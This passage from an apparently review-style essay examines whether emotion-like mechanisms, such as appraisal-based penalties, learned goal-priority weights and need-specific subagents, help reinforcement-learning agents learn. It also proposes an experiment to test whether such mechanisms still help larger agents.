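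Prasad then tested whether any penalty of the same size would have the same effect. He shuffled the coping values between moments, replaced them with random numbers, or based the penalty on a different appraisal. The agents stayed an average of 6.64 squares from the nearest threat with the true values, but only 3.0 to 3.5 squares with any of the substitutes, which removed most or all of the avoidance. The avoidance therefore depended on the penalty arriving when a threat was in view. This is good evidence that an appraisal can guide learning once a designer makes it part of the reward, but here it guided the agents away from the better goal.

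The study also complicates the usual test of a mechanism, which is to remove it. When Prasad removed the added terms, compulsive checking and addiction stopped, but the anxious and traumatised agents kept avoiding what they had learned to fear, because an agent that no longer visits a place can't discover that the penalty has gone. They recovered only with gradual exposure. Removing an emotion mechanism from a trained agent may therefore change nothing, even if the mechanism shaped everything the agent learned, so the comparison has to include agents trained without it from the start.

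### Learning which goal comes first

In the other recent model, the designer adds a component for setting priorities, and training determines what it does. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built an agent in two parts. An inner controller first learns to act under many different trade-offs between achievement, energy and safety. The designers then freeze it and train an outer network whose only reward is a higher-level goal such as long-term survival. At each step, the outer network turns the current state into a set of weights $w$ that add up to 1, and the controller picks an action:

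$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; w_t^{\top} Q(s_t, a, w_t)$$

$Q$ here lists what each action is worth for each of the three objectives. Suppose picking fruit is worth 0.8 for achievement, 0.1 for energy and 0.5 for safety, and going to recharge is worth 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, fruit scores 0.60 and recharging 0.36. If the battery runs low and the outer network changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, fruit scores 0.32 and recharging 0.68. (For simplicity, the example keeps $Q$ the same under both sets of weights.)

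Liu and colleagues' outer network learned when to favour energy without a hand-written rule. In their small exploration worlds, it learned to switch priorities with the situation and often kept one for some time. It also did better than the fixed and hand-written priorities they tested. As in Psi, a priority can last because its cause, such as a low battery, changes slowly.

They call these weights emotional preferences but make no claim about feelings. The weights can change what the agent does in every situation, so they are close to a global control state. The advantage over fixed priorities shows that changing priorities is useful, but not that an agent needs a separate network to change them, since a single network trained directly for survival could also learn to recharge when its battery is low.

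The two-part agent can never do better than the best possible single policy, because the outer network can choose only among behaviours that the inner controller has already learned. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse it can do, which is zero if the controller has learned the best policy. Any advantage over a single network must therefore be that it learns more easily or from less experience. Measuring that advantage would require comparing the two-part agent with a single network of the same total size, and counting the inner controller's training as part of the two-part agent's experience.

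In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of agent that had to keep several bodily variables near their ideal levels. One was a single network that learned from a combined measure of all its needs, and the other was made up of subagents that each learned to serve one need. The divided agents explored more without any added rule for exploration, adapted better when the world changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew. In a combined measure, a surplus of one thing can mask a serious shortage of another, while a subagent for thirst keeps learning about water however much food there is. These results support keeping needs separate during learning, but they are weaker support for an emotion mechanism, because subagents need no alarm or mood to produce these benefits.

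### From small learners to large ones

The gains in these experiments appeared in small agents in simple worlds, usually because the agents had something useful that the baseline lacked. Parisi's robots gained a memory, Sequeira's foragers gained guidance before they caught any prey, and Scheutz's simpler foragers saved the resources that planning would have used. So it is plausible that an emotion-like mechanism helps an agent with little capacity or experience. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had varied the amount of experience. For example, an internal reward for novelty should help most at the beginning and less once the agent knows where the prey is.

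Sequeira and colleagues' search is evidence about a separate claim, that useful internal signals tend to resemble appraisals. Even if they do, that doesn't favour a dedicated emotion component, because most of the signals in the search were quantities that reinforcement learners commonly compute anyway. The result fits Sloman's view at least as well as the view that emotion needs its own mechanism.

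None of these comparisons used a large trained agent, so they don't show whether such an agent would benefit from a designed mechanism. A large recurrent network already has memory and may learn its own signals for danger and need, so an added circuit might duplicate them. The circuit might also supply something that training rarely produces, such as a response to an emergency that is very rare in the training data. The closest evidence comes from steering experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues weakened representations learned by a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these experiments don't show how the model would perform with a designed mechanism added.

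An experimenter could test whether a designed emotion mechanism still helps larger agents by training agents of several sizes in a world with rare, sudden threats. At each size, one group would have a designed alarm and mood, another would have a general-purpose memory with the same inputs and number of parameters, and a third would have neither. Suppose the designed mechanism raised average survival from 100 to 140 steps in the smallest agents, but only from 400 to 402 in the largest. That would suggest that large agents learn an adequate substitute. If the mechanism still raised survival by 40% in the largest agents, and the general-purpose memory did not, the large agents would lack something that the designed mechanism provides.
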